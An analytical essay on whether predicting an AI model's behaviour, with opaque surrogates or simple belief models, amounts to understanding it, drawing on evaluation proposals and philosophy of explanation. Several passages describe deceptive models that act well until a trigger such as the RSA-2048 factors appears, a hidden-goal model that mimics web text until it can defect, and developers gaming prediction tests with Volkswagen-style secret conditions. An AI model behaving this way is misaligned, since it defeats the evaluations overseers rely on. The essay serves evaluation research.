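Hubinger's follow-up post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and argues more generally that some signs of real use are easier for a model to check than for a tester to fake. A cautious model could assume that it is being tested until it sees such a sign. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 could barely tell simulated chats from real ones doesn't remove this worry, because a model this cautious would treat both as tests.

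Someone who understood the model's internals might find the part that checks for the factors, and would then know to worry even if they couldn't trigger it. Hubinger therefore hopes that understanding can succeed where prediction fails, though he admits that this is a long way off. The follow-up lists the key assumption behind each of four kinds of evaluation, but for the kind based on understanding it lists only "???".

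The RSA-2048 argument shows that success on testable cases can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens. Even without deception, skill at predicting a model on one kind of task may not be enough for another. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two sets of reasoning questions, then moved them to a third. The forecasters needed up to 600 steps of further training on the new set, but none for new variants within a set.

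### Turner's next-token test

A few months after Hubinger's first post, Alex Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023) proposed making prediction a condition of approval. Developers would receive several hundred new prompts from a government and have to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running the model. After "In the year 2042, humans finally", for instance, they might predict "unlocked" with probability 0.04 and "achieved" with 0.015.

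The predictions needn't be perfect, but the average error would have to stay within a fixed tolerance. Turner didn't give an exact formula. One possibility, for $N$ prompts and the $k$ likeliest tokens after each, is

$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\ln \hat{p}_{ij} - \ln p_{ij}\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability for token $j$ after prompt $i$, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the developers' prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If they predict 0.02 for "unlocked" and the true figure is 0.04, the error on that token is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The government could give more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an agent.

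Turner thought the rule would push companies to build more predictable models and to pay for research on predicting them. It would also deal with developers who ask for quick approval because they have only slightly fine-tuned an old model. If they understand the change, they should be able to predict its effects.

He admitted that the test might be too strict. Researchers would probably fail it even on a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights, tiny by 2023 standards, without a serious effort and a solution to superposition (the way networks represent many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons). A regulator could start by allowing a large margin of error and reduce it over time.

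Turner answers the argument about similar models with a rule that developers may use other AI systems to make their predictions only if they can predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. A similar model that nobody understands fails this condition, and so would Levy and colleagues' forecasters. However, much current research uses one language model to interpret another, and the rule would stop developers from using such tools during the test unless they could predict the tools' outputs too.

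His other answer is that very precise prediction would force developers to model the network's internals, at least implicitly. Hubinger had suggested that the best way to predict language models in 2023 was to get good at predicting text from the web. Turner agreed that this would help, but thought developers would have to understand the model to get the error below a certain level.

Hubinger replied under Turner's post with a counterexample in which a superintelligent model has a hidden goal and predicts web text only because this serves that goal for now. A forecaster can treat the model as a nearly perfect predictor of web text and ignore everything else about it. The forecasts will be as accurate as the forecaster's own predictions of web text, but they will fail as soon as the model detects a good opportunity to act on its goal.

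Turner suspected that the exact probabilities would still reveal something about the algorithm producing them, though he was unsure how much. He also accepted that many algorithms could produce the same probabilities within the tolerance, so 200 prompts might not be enough to tell them apart.

Levy and colleagues' results suggest a different weakness in Turner's second answer. Their forecasters probably learn something about how the target works, since they beat frontier models that read the same text. But what they learn is stored in their weights, and the developer needn't know any of it. Precise prediction may well require a model of the internals, as Turner says, without requiring a person to have one. His second answer therefore depends on the helper rule.

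It is also unclear how much access to a model's internals currently helps with prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt edits either from the transcript alone or with up to five readings of the target's activations. None of the three interpretability tools tested improved its predictions, and this held for two targets and three families of predictor. The readings usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may be more useful for complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. But a prediction test on simple behaviours like those in the study would mainly measure how well the predictor reads transcripts.

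### What Turner conceded

Turner first presented his test as a sufficient condition for releasing a powerful model. Hubinger objected that the test would miss some kinds of bad models, and that nobody had a strong reason to believe those kinds were unrealistic. Without such a reason, he argued, the test couldn't certify a model as safe. Turner came to agree, and on 26 June 2023 he edited his post to call the test one tool among several. He also added that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely.

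On 26 March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal because he didn't believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue different aims later. The withdrawal removes much of his reason for wanting such a strict rule, but it doesn't settle whether predicting a model shows that one understands it. It also doesn't refute the test for someone who still worries about deceptive models.

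During the exchange Turner also suggested a harder version, in which developers predict what the model will do after someone edits its activations, for example by switching off one of its components or inserting activations from another prompt. Knowledge of web text wouldn't be enough for this, because the web contains no examples of what a network writes after such edits.

### Passing without understanding

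Other readers of Turner's post looked for ways to cheat the test. A developer could build a model that is simple and predictable unless some secret condition holds, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. Turner took this possibility seriously. A developer could also train the model to follow basic word statistics just closely enough for a table of those statistics to pass, but Turner expected this to damage the model's performance too much to be worthwhile. A developer close to passing could make the model more predictable only on the kinds of prompt likely to come up in the test.

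A developer could also exploit the helper rule by splitting a large network into simple operations and predicting each one separately. If each operation counts as an approved helper, the developer can chain them together and reproduce the whole model without understanding it. Turner had already seen this problem and said that the rule should apply to any combination of helpers as well as to each one.

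A reader also noted that, if the test is taken literally, a model would pass when its developer correctly predicts that it will do harm. Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability, so a regulator would need to judge separately whether the predicted behaviour is acceptable.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, develops an easier test from Hubinger's brief discussion. It asks whether developers can use the test results they already have to predict the results of new tests. In a hypothetical licensing system, it would work like this:

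1. A developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator.
2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same kind of task, possibly with more varied inputs.
3. The developer's staff work in a monitored place where they can't run the new tests on the model. The regulator gives them a detailed description of each test.
4. They predict whether the model will succeed at each one, yes or no.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

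If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other claims about the model. It might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chan puts chance accuracy at about 50 per cent for yes/no questions. That baseline is too low if the model succeeds at most of the tasks, because always answering "yes" would beat it. He also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. As with trained surrogates, the comparison should now include a capable language model.

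The regulator could make the forecasting harder by describing the new tests only in outline, providing fewer of the earlier results, or limiting the forecasters' time, computing power and contact with the model. Chan warns that if the limits are too tight, nobody will be able to predict the behaviour of even a well-understood model.

Underestimating a dangerous ability could do more harm than overestimating it, but if regulators punish only underestimates, developers will exaggerate the danger. To prevent this, Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the prediction, so that a correct answer with vague or faulty reasons scores lower than the same answer with good ones.

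He is unsure whether any of this is worth doing. A developer who doubts its test results could run more tests, and if these also go well, the model may be safe even though some results were surprising. Perhaps, too, hardly anyone can predict such results, in which case the scores wouldn't separate good developers from bad ones. The first doubt seems stronger for tests that are cheap and safe to run than for those that could cause damage.

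### Which tests an opaque surrogate would pass

A surrogate is opaque if the developer can't follow how it reaches its predictions. An accurate opaque surrogate would pass any test that scores only the answers and lets the developer choose the method. Forbidding the developer to run the target model makes little difference, because the developer could run a slightly altered copy, which is technically another model. Limits on time and computing power during the test don't help much either, because the developer can train the surrogate beforehand. Once trained, Levy and colleagues' forecasters need only one pass through the text.

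A surrogate that uses only text could not predict the effects of Turner's activation edits. But a developer could apply the same edit to a near-copy of the target, which would probably respond similarly. A developer could also train a predictor on records of earlier edits, as Li, Guo and colleagues did to predict the effect of replacing activations.

Grading the reasons for a prediction, as Chan suggests, would catch a developer whose only reason is the surrogate's output. It is less clear how to grade a developer who can show that the surrogate matched the target in 95 per cent of 2,000 earlier tests, which is a good reason to trust the prediction but doesn't explain the behaviour. The developer could also use a language model to write a plausible explanation, which the grader would then have to check by experiment. Of all these conditions, only Turner's helper rule excludes opaque surrogates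 outright, and only if it also covers combinations of helpers and somebody can enforce it.

A failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a pass, depending on how hard the test is. Let $a$ be the probability that a developer who understands its model passes, and $b$ the probability that one who doesn't passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the developer understands the model by $a/b$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. The values of $a$ and $b$ in this table are invented for illustration.

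| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy yes/no test, any method | 0.9 | 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Next-token test with the helper rule | 0.05 | 0.001 | × 50 | × 0.95 |
| Next-token test, opaque copies allowed | 0.9 | 0.9 | × 1 | × 1 |

If the regulator initially puts the probability that the developer understands its model at 50 per cent, passing the easy test raises it only to 60 per cent, while failing lowers it to 20. This fits Chan's proposal, which treats poor predictions as a warning. Passing Turner's strict test would be strong evidence of understanding, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from a failure, because at present even developers who understand their models well would probably fail. If developers can use opaque copies, those who understand their models and those who don't pass equally often,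 so the result is uninformative.

These figures concern understanding in general, and they don't solve the problem of untestable cases. For the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, a yes/no test of whether it will behave well has a $b$ of almost 1, because a developer who knows nothing about the model can answer "yes" every time and be right.

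## What understanding requires beyond correct prediction

A developer's correct forecasts would prove that it understood its model if predicting something and explaining it were the same achievement. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that they very nearly are. On their account an explanation is an argument whose premises are general laws $L$ and particular facts $C$, and whose conclusion $E$ describes the event:

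$$L_1, \dots, L_n,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E,$$

where the symbol before $E$ means "therefore". Suppose a pipe bursts overnight. Water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full, and the temperature fell to −10 °C, so the pipe burst. Someone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the burst. The only difference is whether we learn of $E$ before or after we put the argument together.

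If explaining an answer only meant deducing it from a general statement and particular facts, an accurate surrogate would come close to explaining its target. The general statement would be "The target always gives the surrogate's answer", and the particular fact would be the surrogate's answer to a given prompt. The target's answer follows from the two. Hubinger's developer, who trains a similar model and watches it, would then have an explanation after all.

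### Predictions that explain nothing

An observation can predict an event without explaining it. When a barometer falls sharply, a storm usually follows, so the reading is a good basis for a forecast. But the reading doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain.

The second example relies on the laws of optics, so Hempel can't object that it involves no law of nature. He could make that objection to the barometer example, since the link between barometers and storms fails whenever a barometer is broken. A flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$ when the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics explain the length of the shadow. The same equation,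 rearranged as $h = s\tan\theta$, correctly gives the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

A surrogate that is a sibling of the target model is like the barometer, because the same training data and procedure shaped both models' behaviour. A surrogate trained to predict the target is more like the shadow, because the target's behaviour produced the records it learned from. Neither surrogate's behaviour causes the target's, and retraining the surrogate would leave the target unchanged.

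The other half of Hempel's thesis, that we could have predicted anything we can explain, also has problems. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains a patient's paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so no doctor could have predicted that this patient would. Language models produce many such cases because they choose their words partly at random. If an instruction raises the rate at which a model lies from one reply in a million to one in a thousand, the instruction helps to explain a particular lie that nobody could have predicted. A developer who understands the model should still be able to predict roughly how likely such a lie is.

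Understanding requires something besides correct prediction, and philosophers have made several proposals about what that is. Whether a developer with an accurate but opaque surrogate understands the AI model depends on which proposal one accepts.

### Grasping an explanation

Michael Strevens holds that a person understands why something happened when they grasp a correct explanation of it, so his account depends heavily on what counts as grasping. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart draws on a list by Alison Hills, who thinks that understanding why $p$ requires a correct belief that $q$ explains $p$ and six abilities. The person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, infer $p$ from $q$, infer what would follow if $q$ had been slightly different, identify $q$ as the explanation of $p$, and identify the right explanation if $p$ had been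 slightly different.

Beisbart asks whether scientists who have trained a neural network and use it successfully, without knowing much about its workings, meet conditions of this kind. He spells out the argument implicit in such a network's prediction. For a surrogate $S$ it would run:

1. The prompt is $x$.
2. For every prompt, the target gives the answer that $S$ gives.
3. Therefore the target will answer $S(x)$.

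The developer may have excellent reasons to believe the second premise, such as a long record of matches. But the premise doesn't state a law, a cause or a mechanism, or fit the case into a pattern that also covers other things. The surrogate's weights may contain an explanation, but the developer has only a justified belief that one exists, which Beisbart compares to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing it oneself. On Strevens's account, this developer doesn't understand the target.

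Weather forecasting is a useful comparison. Weyn and colleagues combined the forecasts of 32 neural networks with almost no meteorology built in, and got results only slightly worse than those of a leading physical model. A physical model includes the equations of fluid motion, which also explain how other fluids behave. Its forecasts therefore have an explanatory basis that nobody can identify in the networks.

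Researchers can sometimes extract an explanation from a neural network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Nobody has a comparable theory of language models to build into a surrogate.

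He also points out that scientists usually want to explain a phenomenon, such as a thunderstorm, whereas the network outputs a long list of temperatures and pressures. Similarly, a surrogate may predict a target's exact reply to a user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer, but the developer wants to know why the target gives in, and most of the words in the reply are irrelevant to that.

### Saying what would happen if things were different

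Surrogates can more easily count as providing understanding on James Woodward's account. He holds that a generalisation relating $X$ to $Y$ explains $Y$ if it correctly states how $Y$ would change under some interventions on $X$. An intervention is a change made from outside that affects $Y$ only through $X$. Understanding $Y$ means being able to answer such what-if questions. On this account, a barometer reading doesn't explain the weather, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, because lengthening it by tilting the ground wouldn't make the pole taller.

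A developer can use an opaque surrogate to answer many what-if questions about changes to the prompt and, if the surrogate is a near-copy of the target, about changes to the activations or the training data. If the surrogate is as accurate on these changes as on ordinary prompts, the developer can correctly answer nearly every what-if question about the target, which meets Woodward's condition taken at face value.

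It is less obvious that the answers are the developer's own. Someone with a calculator can tell you that 17 × 23 is 391, and can multiply any other pair of numbers, without understanding multiplication. Hills's list requires more than giving the right answer, because the person has to infer the changed outcome from the changed facts. A developer who reads answers off a surrogate infers them only from the surrogate's reliability.

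A serious argument for counting a surrogate's predictions as understanding is that scientists routinely use computers to answer what-if questions. A climatologist can understand the climate without being able to solve the equations by hand. Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if that person always carries it and trusts it. A surrogate that the developer consults constantly might similarly be part of how the developer thinks. However, the developer can't read the surrogate's weights, whereas the notebook's owner can read the notebook and the climatologist knows which equations the computer is solving.

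A practical way to test whether a developer understands a model is to take the surrogate away and ask how the model would respond to a change the developer has never tried. Gemma-3-27B, for example, usually misread a short program until researchers renamed its parameters, which had been called "max" and "min". A surrogate could forecast that result without helping the developer predict what will happen with the next program. A developer who concludes that misleading names distract the model can say what would probably happen with a parameter called "total" that isn't a total. They may well have got the idea from a hundred runs of the surrogate, in which case the surrogate helped them to understand. But if they still have to run it for every new question, the surrogate is answering the what-if questions for them.

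This makes ownership a matter of degree, which seems right. It also means that how much a surrogate contributes to understanding depends on what the developer does with it between predictions.

### Seeing consequences without exact calculation

Henk de Regt makes a similar demand explicit. According to Beisbart, de Regt holds that a phenomenon is understood if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to someone insofar as they can draw inferences from it without doing exact calculations. One example is the theory that a gas consists of tiny moving particles. If you heat a gas in a sealed container, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Anyone who thinks of the gas this way can infer this without calculating the new pressure.

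By this standard an opaque surrogate is close to the worst case, because we can only find out what follows from it by doing the whole calculation. Making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligible. A formula that a person can read might be intelligible even if its predictions were less accurate, provided it fitted the evidence well enough to count as an explanation.

Intelligibility depends on a person's skill as well as on the theory. Someone who has spent months testing a model often has a fair idea of how it will respond to a new request, which would partly satisfy De Regt's test. But they have no theory from which the expectation follows, so they probably don't meet the rest of his definition.

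A developer who fails all of these tests can still learn something about the target. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a subject, which can consist partly in knowing how its parts are related. If a surrogate shows that the target abandons correct answers mostly in conversations where it also flatters the user, the developer knows more about the target's behaviour as a whole, though not why it does either.

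### Is opacity really the obstacle?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, separates understanding a model from using it to understand something else. She argues that the second is usually limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is meant to explain. On her view, our inability to see how the surrogate works, which has so far seemed to be the problem, is mostly not the problem.

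Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid. Each counter stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule doesn't require anything that extreme. The lesson is the same whether the grid is a chessboard or a computer program, and whatever language the program is in. Schelling lacked evidence that a preference for similar neighbours affects where people live. Until researchers began to test this in the 1990s, he had shown only how segregation could arise.

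Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are, in her view, equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence for the link | What people can understand with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spots melanoma in photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already know that the look of a mole matters | Why a particular mole needs attention |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Mixed: it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests | Which correlations deserve further study |
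| Guesses sexual orientation from photographs | Very weak: it relies on grooming and the conventions of dating profiles | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, the third network could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the photographs came from a dating site, and prenatal hormones don't determine how people pose for them. The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much we can understand with them, so Sullivan concludes that the link accounts for the difference.

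She concedes, importantly for surrogates, that people can understand very little by using a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. She thinks neural networks are different, because their makers know how they trained them and can use methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result.

### What the critics say

Critics accept that the link matters but deny that this makes opacity unimportant. The comparison of three networks can't show that opacity is unimportant, because all three are equally opaque. Similarly, if three plants get the same poor light and different amounts of water, they will grow differently because of the water, but all three might do better in the sun.

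They also doubt that a trained network is much like Schelling's board. We can state his rule in a sentence and reason about its effects. Similarly, a scientist needn't know how a program computes $7! = 5{,}040$, because the definition of a factorial determines the right answer for every input. There is no such definition for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even with images of only 28 × 28 black or white pixels, there are $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them. A saliency map describes how the network handles one image and may be a poor guide to how it handles the next.

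I think the strongest objection is that opacity and link uncertainty aren't separate. To find out whether the orientation network was linked to facial structure, somebody had to discover that it was using hair and make-up, which is a fact about how the network works. Evidence about the link is often evidence about the inside of the model, so it is hard to see how people could remove all doubt about the link while remaining ignorant of how the model works.

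Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* replies to different critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, but it also narrows this disagreement. She says that people must at least know a model's general goal, and that the important question is which aspects of its workings they need to know to secure the link in a particular case. This allows for some examination of the model's internal workings. She also discusses a network that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia very accurately and classified patients with asthma as low-risk. They were low-risk only because hospitals already gave them special treatment, so using the network to decide whom to treat would have endangered them.

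In the same reply she says that a model can be useful for understanding without being an explanation itself. It can lead people to an explanation by suggesting a hypothesis, which they then confirm with other evidence. Beisbart agrees that networks can contribute to understanding in this way, so the two sides disagree less on this point than it first appears.

Sullivan concedes more in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She argues that when a mistake would do serious harm, people need stronger evidence for the link and a better check that the what-if claims they draw from a model are faithful to how it works. She accepts that current methods for checking this can mislead. If so, opacity matters most in the cases that safety evaluators care about, and her original claim is easiest to defend where the stakes are low.

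### A well-supported link between two opaque models

Suppose a sibling model gives the same answers as the target on 97 per cent of prompts, including new kinds of prompt and deliberately edited prompts. By the standards of this field, the link between the two models is well supported. Does the developer now understand the target?

A strong link between the sibling and the target doesn't seem to be enough for understanding, and the melanoma network helps to show why. Doctors could understand something with that opaque network because it was linked to moles, a subject with an established science. The sibling is linked to another opaque model, and there is no established science of why language models give in to pressure. A strong link lets a developer apply an explanation of the sibling to the target, but until someone finds that explanation, the developer can only carry over predictions.

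Sullivan could accept this. She agrees that opacity gets in the way when the question is how a model itself works, and questions about the target are often of that kind. But some are about its history, such as which training examples taught it to claim that unfinished work is finished. Hubinger's suggested experiment, retraining without the suspect examples, could answer that question for a sibling without anyone opening either model. The main concern would then be the strength of the link between sibling and target, as Sullivan says. The developer would need evidence that the same examples had the same effect on the target, and high agreement on ordinary prompts isn't enough for that.

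Neuroscientists face a similar choice. Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that the aims of prediction and understanding can diverge, because the neural networks that best predict brain activity are harder to learn from than the simpler models they replaced. Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner deny that there is any fundamental trade-off. They think complex models give scientists a new source of insight to combine with what they learn by older methods. The two views conflict less if we consider how many models scientists can keep. A scientist limited to one may well have to give up some accuracy to get a model they can follow, but a research group can keep the accurate model and use it to look for a simpler account.

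### Explanations as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that explanations compress our observations and generalise to new ones. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions can run to millions of entries, but an equation and the starting position reproduce the whole table and also give the positions nobody recorded. There is nothing to understand in a purely random series of observations, because nothing shorter than the series will reproduce it.

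Compression alone isn't enough, as they acknowledge, since a zip file of the pendulum data is no easier to understand than the original. People also have to be able to use the compressed version. This helps describe what an opaque copy lacks. A copy with as many weights as the target compresses nothing. A distilled model with a twentieth of the weights does compress the target, but like the zip file, it is no easier for a person to understand.

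A developer can already use a finished model as a flawless surrogate for itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd it is that researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the model, yet still don't know why it does what it does. Greater predictive accuracy can't supply that explanation, because the surrogate is already perfectly accurate.

They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. The second standard would rule out many surrogates that reach the right answer by a different route. But on its own it would also admit an exact copy of the model, so an explanation has to be something people can follow as well as match the activations.

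It is not known whether both demands can be met at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand whatever is important in how such systems behave. They say that their field depends on this conjecture, but they do not argue that it is true. If important parts of a model's computation use concepts that no human can learn, opaque surrogates may be the best anyone can do for those parts.

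### A test case: beliefs that predict choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether one could predict a language model's choices by supposing that it has a belief about some unknown fact and acts on that belief, which is an account of its behaviour that a person can follow.

The researchers used three settings. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each setting had 500 cases, and the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having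 the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One version gave the model a rule to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. Another made it nine times as bad to miss a sick patient as to screen a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should start saying yes at the same probability, 10 per cent, in all three versions, since a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above $1/(r+1)$.

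The account gives each case a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the fact is true. The probability of answering yes to decision $j$ is then

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fitted to the model's past answers and $\beta_j$ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The constants set the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply it switches. Suppose, for illustration, that this tipping point is 10 per cent and $\beta_j$ is 3. A model with a belief of 20 per cent will say yes about 92 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 5 per cent will do so about 10 per cent of the time.

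To test the account, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. They tried nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the more capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable.

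Two more elaborate versions, one with two hidden numbers per case and one with more flexible curves, did no better. This is weak evidence for Crook and Kästner's side, because the simpler account lost no accuracy here. Smolin and Wilder don't report a comparison with an opaque predictor, though, so the simple account may still be less accurate than the best of those.

For the best models, the account's predictions also remained accurate in new situations. The researchers replaced the separate constants for each decision with a single pair and used the tipping point stated or implied by the prompt. They then fitted this version to two of the three settings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three ways of posing the decision.

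### What an equally accurate copy would lack

An opaque copy of GPT-5.6 Terra could predict the same answers as well as the belief account does. It would also generalise to new settings, because the developer could give it the new prompt. The ability to generalise therefore distinguishes the belief account from a predictor fitted to a fixed list of questions, but not from a copy.

The difference is that the developer can work out what the model will do without running anything. A developer who knows that the model puts a patient's risk at 20 per cent can tell that it will recommend screening if told to use a threshold of 10 per cent, and probably will not if told to use 33. They can also tell that treating a missed diagnosis as worse will lead to more screening. This is what de Regt asks for, and the developer plainly works out the what-if answers themselves. The account also compresses the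 model's behaviour into about 44 adjustable numbers for one model in one setting, plus one belief for each case.

The belief account also estimates a model's degree of belief separately from its reluctance to gamble, whereas a copy reproduces only their combined effect. Some of the weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. A good copy would refuse the same bets, but the developer would still have to work out whether the model thought the event unlikely or was reluctant to gamble. Separate estimates could help in judging whether a model has lied, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise.

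But the account covers only one-off decisions about facts that are either true or false, and it doesn't explain why the model puts the patient's risk at 20 per cent. The developer has to ask the model for that figure, though one question is usually enough. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The belief also doesn't always belong to the model as a whole. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before answering, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for that case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

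A model's stated probability predicts its decision, but both are effects of whatever the model computes when it reads the prompt, just as a barometer reading and a storm are both effects of air pressure. The belief $z$ is a candidate for this common cause, but so far it is only a number that fits the answers. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they leave open what the internal state would have to be like to count as a belief.

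To help settle this, researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks $z$, push the activations along it, and see whether all 16 answers shift together by the amounts the formula predicts. If they did, the developer would have evidence of a cause, and a much better claim to understand the choices on Strevens's and Woodward's accounts. If only the stated probability moved, the number would be an indicator that doesn't drive the decisions. An opaque copy would probably respond to the same push in the same way, but a developer who had only the copy would have had no reason to try that direction and no expectation to test.

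## Copies that predict minds and brains

Many chess players guess an opponent's next move by picturing the board from the other side and deciding what they would play. According to simulation theory, people routinely predict one another in this way. They imagine being in the other person's situation, notice what they themselves would think or do, and attribute the result to that person. If the theory is right, we use our own minds as models of similar minds, and we can ask whether predicting people like this is a way of understanding them.

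The modern theory dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed it in separate articles. Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* argued that we make sense of others using a "replicative" strategy rather than a "functional" one. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of the theory in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains that the theory is attractive partly because, if our own brains can stand in for other people's, we don't need to store general information about how people work.

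### Running a similar mind

Two critics of the theory, Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, spell out how such a simulation might work:

1. You disconnect your decision-making from the systems that control your actions, so that reaching a decision doesn't make you act on it.
2. You feed in the other person's beliefs and desires in place of your own.
3. You let your decision-making run.
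4. You predict that the other person will do what you decided.

You can predict your own behaviour with the same procedure. In Gordon's example, you imagine hearing footsteps in the basement and ask yourself what to do now.

The rival view, called the theory theory, is that people apply a largely unconscious theory of how minds work, much as speakers apply grammatical rules they couldn't state. One of its laws might be that someone who wants an outcome, and believes an action will bring it about, will normally decide on that action. If you know your neighbour wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells them, you can deduce where she will go. Stich and Nichols compare the two views to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or watch a model of the aeroplane in a wind tunnel.

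Some simulations also depend on a theory. A weather program simulates the atmosphere, but only because its programmers knew the equations. Goldman therefore distinguished simulations driven by a theory from those driven by a process similar to the target's, in a passage that Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes. Suppose that a process $F$ takes the target's mind from one state to the next, and a process $G$ does the same for the simulator's. If the target starts in state $s$ and the simulator in state $s'$, then

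$$G = F \ \text{ and } \ s' = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad G^n(s') = F^n(s),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. The two end in the same state even if nobody could say what $F$ is or how it works. Goldman's own version asks only for relevant similarity, both in the process and in the starting state.

Running a sibling model on a prompt fits this description well. A trained predictor fits it less well, because its weights store regularities learned from records of the target's behaviour, and these are close to what theory theorists mean by an unconscious theory. Levy and colleagues' forecasters are a mixture, since they began as copies of the target and were then trained on records of its behaviour.

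We can't tell which kind of surrogate we have from a good match in outputs alone. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this problem for definitions of simulation that require only resemblance. Someone could picture a banana accurately by reasoning from a detailed knowledge of vision. The picture would resemble what another person sees, but a theory would have produced it. Hurley concluded that simulation means reusing the mechanism that produced the original state. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either, because you could reuse your visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while the other person looks at a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires both resemblance and reuse. When researchers measure fidelity, they normally measure only resemblance.

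### Errors that a similar mind shouldn't make

Someone who relies on a theory will mispredict whatever the theory leaves out. Someone who runs a similar mind needn't know about its quirks, because their own mind has them too. Stich and Nichols used this difference to argue against simulation theory, with three experiments whose results surprise almost everyone:

- Shoppers compared several garments, such as nightgowns or tights, that were secretly identical. They strongly preferred the ones on the right, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them.
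- People who had bought a one-dollar lottery ticket were asked to sell it back. Those who had simply been handed a ticket wanted $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own wanted $8.67.
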